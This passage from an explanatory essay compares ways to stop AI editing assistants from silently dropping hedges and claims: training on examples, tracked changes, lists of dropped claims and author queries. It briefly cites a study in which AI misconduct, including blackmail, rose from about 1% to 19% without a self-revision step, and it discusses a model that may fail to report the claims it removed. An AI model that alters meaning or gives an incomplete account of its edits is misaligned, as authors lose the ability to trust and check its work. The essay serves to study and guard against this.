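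Applied to editing, the first approach would use many drafts containing "probably" and "may", each paired with an edit that kept them. A model trained this way might pass a test made of similar sentences and still delete "I dunno, maybe it's just my class". For the second approach, a developer could write conversations in which someone editing a colleague's report asks how far to go. The model would explain that the colleague will have to answer for the text, and that a small trial is a good reason to sound unsure. Testing whether the lesson carried over would require other kinds of text, such as dialect, sarcasm and personal stories.

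This approach may not work as well for editing as it did for ethics. A model can recognize blackmail and refuse it, but it can drop a hedge as a side effect of tightening a sentence. It might explain the principle correctly in conversation and still break it in the next edit. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. Choosing examples by scores from the preference model Anthropic used in training worked worse than using a judge with specific instructions. Similarly, a developer who chose editing examples by general quality ratings might teach the model to polish the user's writing instead of preserving what it says.

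### Tracked changes, lists and queries

No training or prompting method will catch every error, so the author needs a way to find those that remain. The table compares three ways to do this, but no published experiment appears to have tested them against each other.

| Remedy | Shows well | Can miss or hide | Cost to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes | Small changes, such as a deleted "not" | A lost claim in a heavily rewritten text | Rises with the number of changes |
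| List of dropped claims | Omissions from a shortened text | Claims the model misread | A few lines to read |
| Author query | Ambiguity, or a close choice between two cuts | Anything the model doesn't recognize as doubtful | An answer before the edit is finished |

Ordinary software can produce tracked changes by comparing the two texts, so they don't depend on the model's account of its edits. They work well for grammar corrections. In the 40-word version of the memo, though, most of the original would be crossed out, and the author would have to work out which deletions removed a claim and which removed padding.

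*Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, describes systems that return only a list of edits for software to apply. Everything outside the list stays as the writer wrote it, and these systems are reportedly five to ten times faster than those that rewrite the whole sentence. Their edits usually cover single words, so they sometimes miss improvements that involve a longer phrase. A writer could accept or reject each edit, but the software would need to group edits that depend on each other. Otherwise, if two edits changed "the nurse skips" to "the nurses skip", a writer who accepted only the first would be left with "the nurses skips".

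A list of dropped claims suits shortening better. For the version of the memo that seemed to support the web form, the list should have read: "Left out: your opposition to closing the line, the size of the trial and the man who smelled gas." The model that wrote that version might not have produced this list, because a model that misread the author's conclusion wouldn't list it as missing. It would be safer to have a separate model list the claims before the edit and check them afterwards. The list of dropped claims should also mention claims that the edit made firmer or broader, which are easy to overlook because they are still in the text.

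An assistant can prevent an error, rather than reveal it afterwards, by asking the author what to keep before shortening the memo. For example, it could ask, "Do you want to keep the £900 saving or the gas call?" She could answer in seconds, but if the assistant asked about all six claims, she might find it just as easy to shorten the memo herself.
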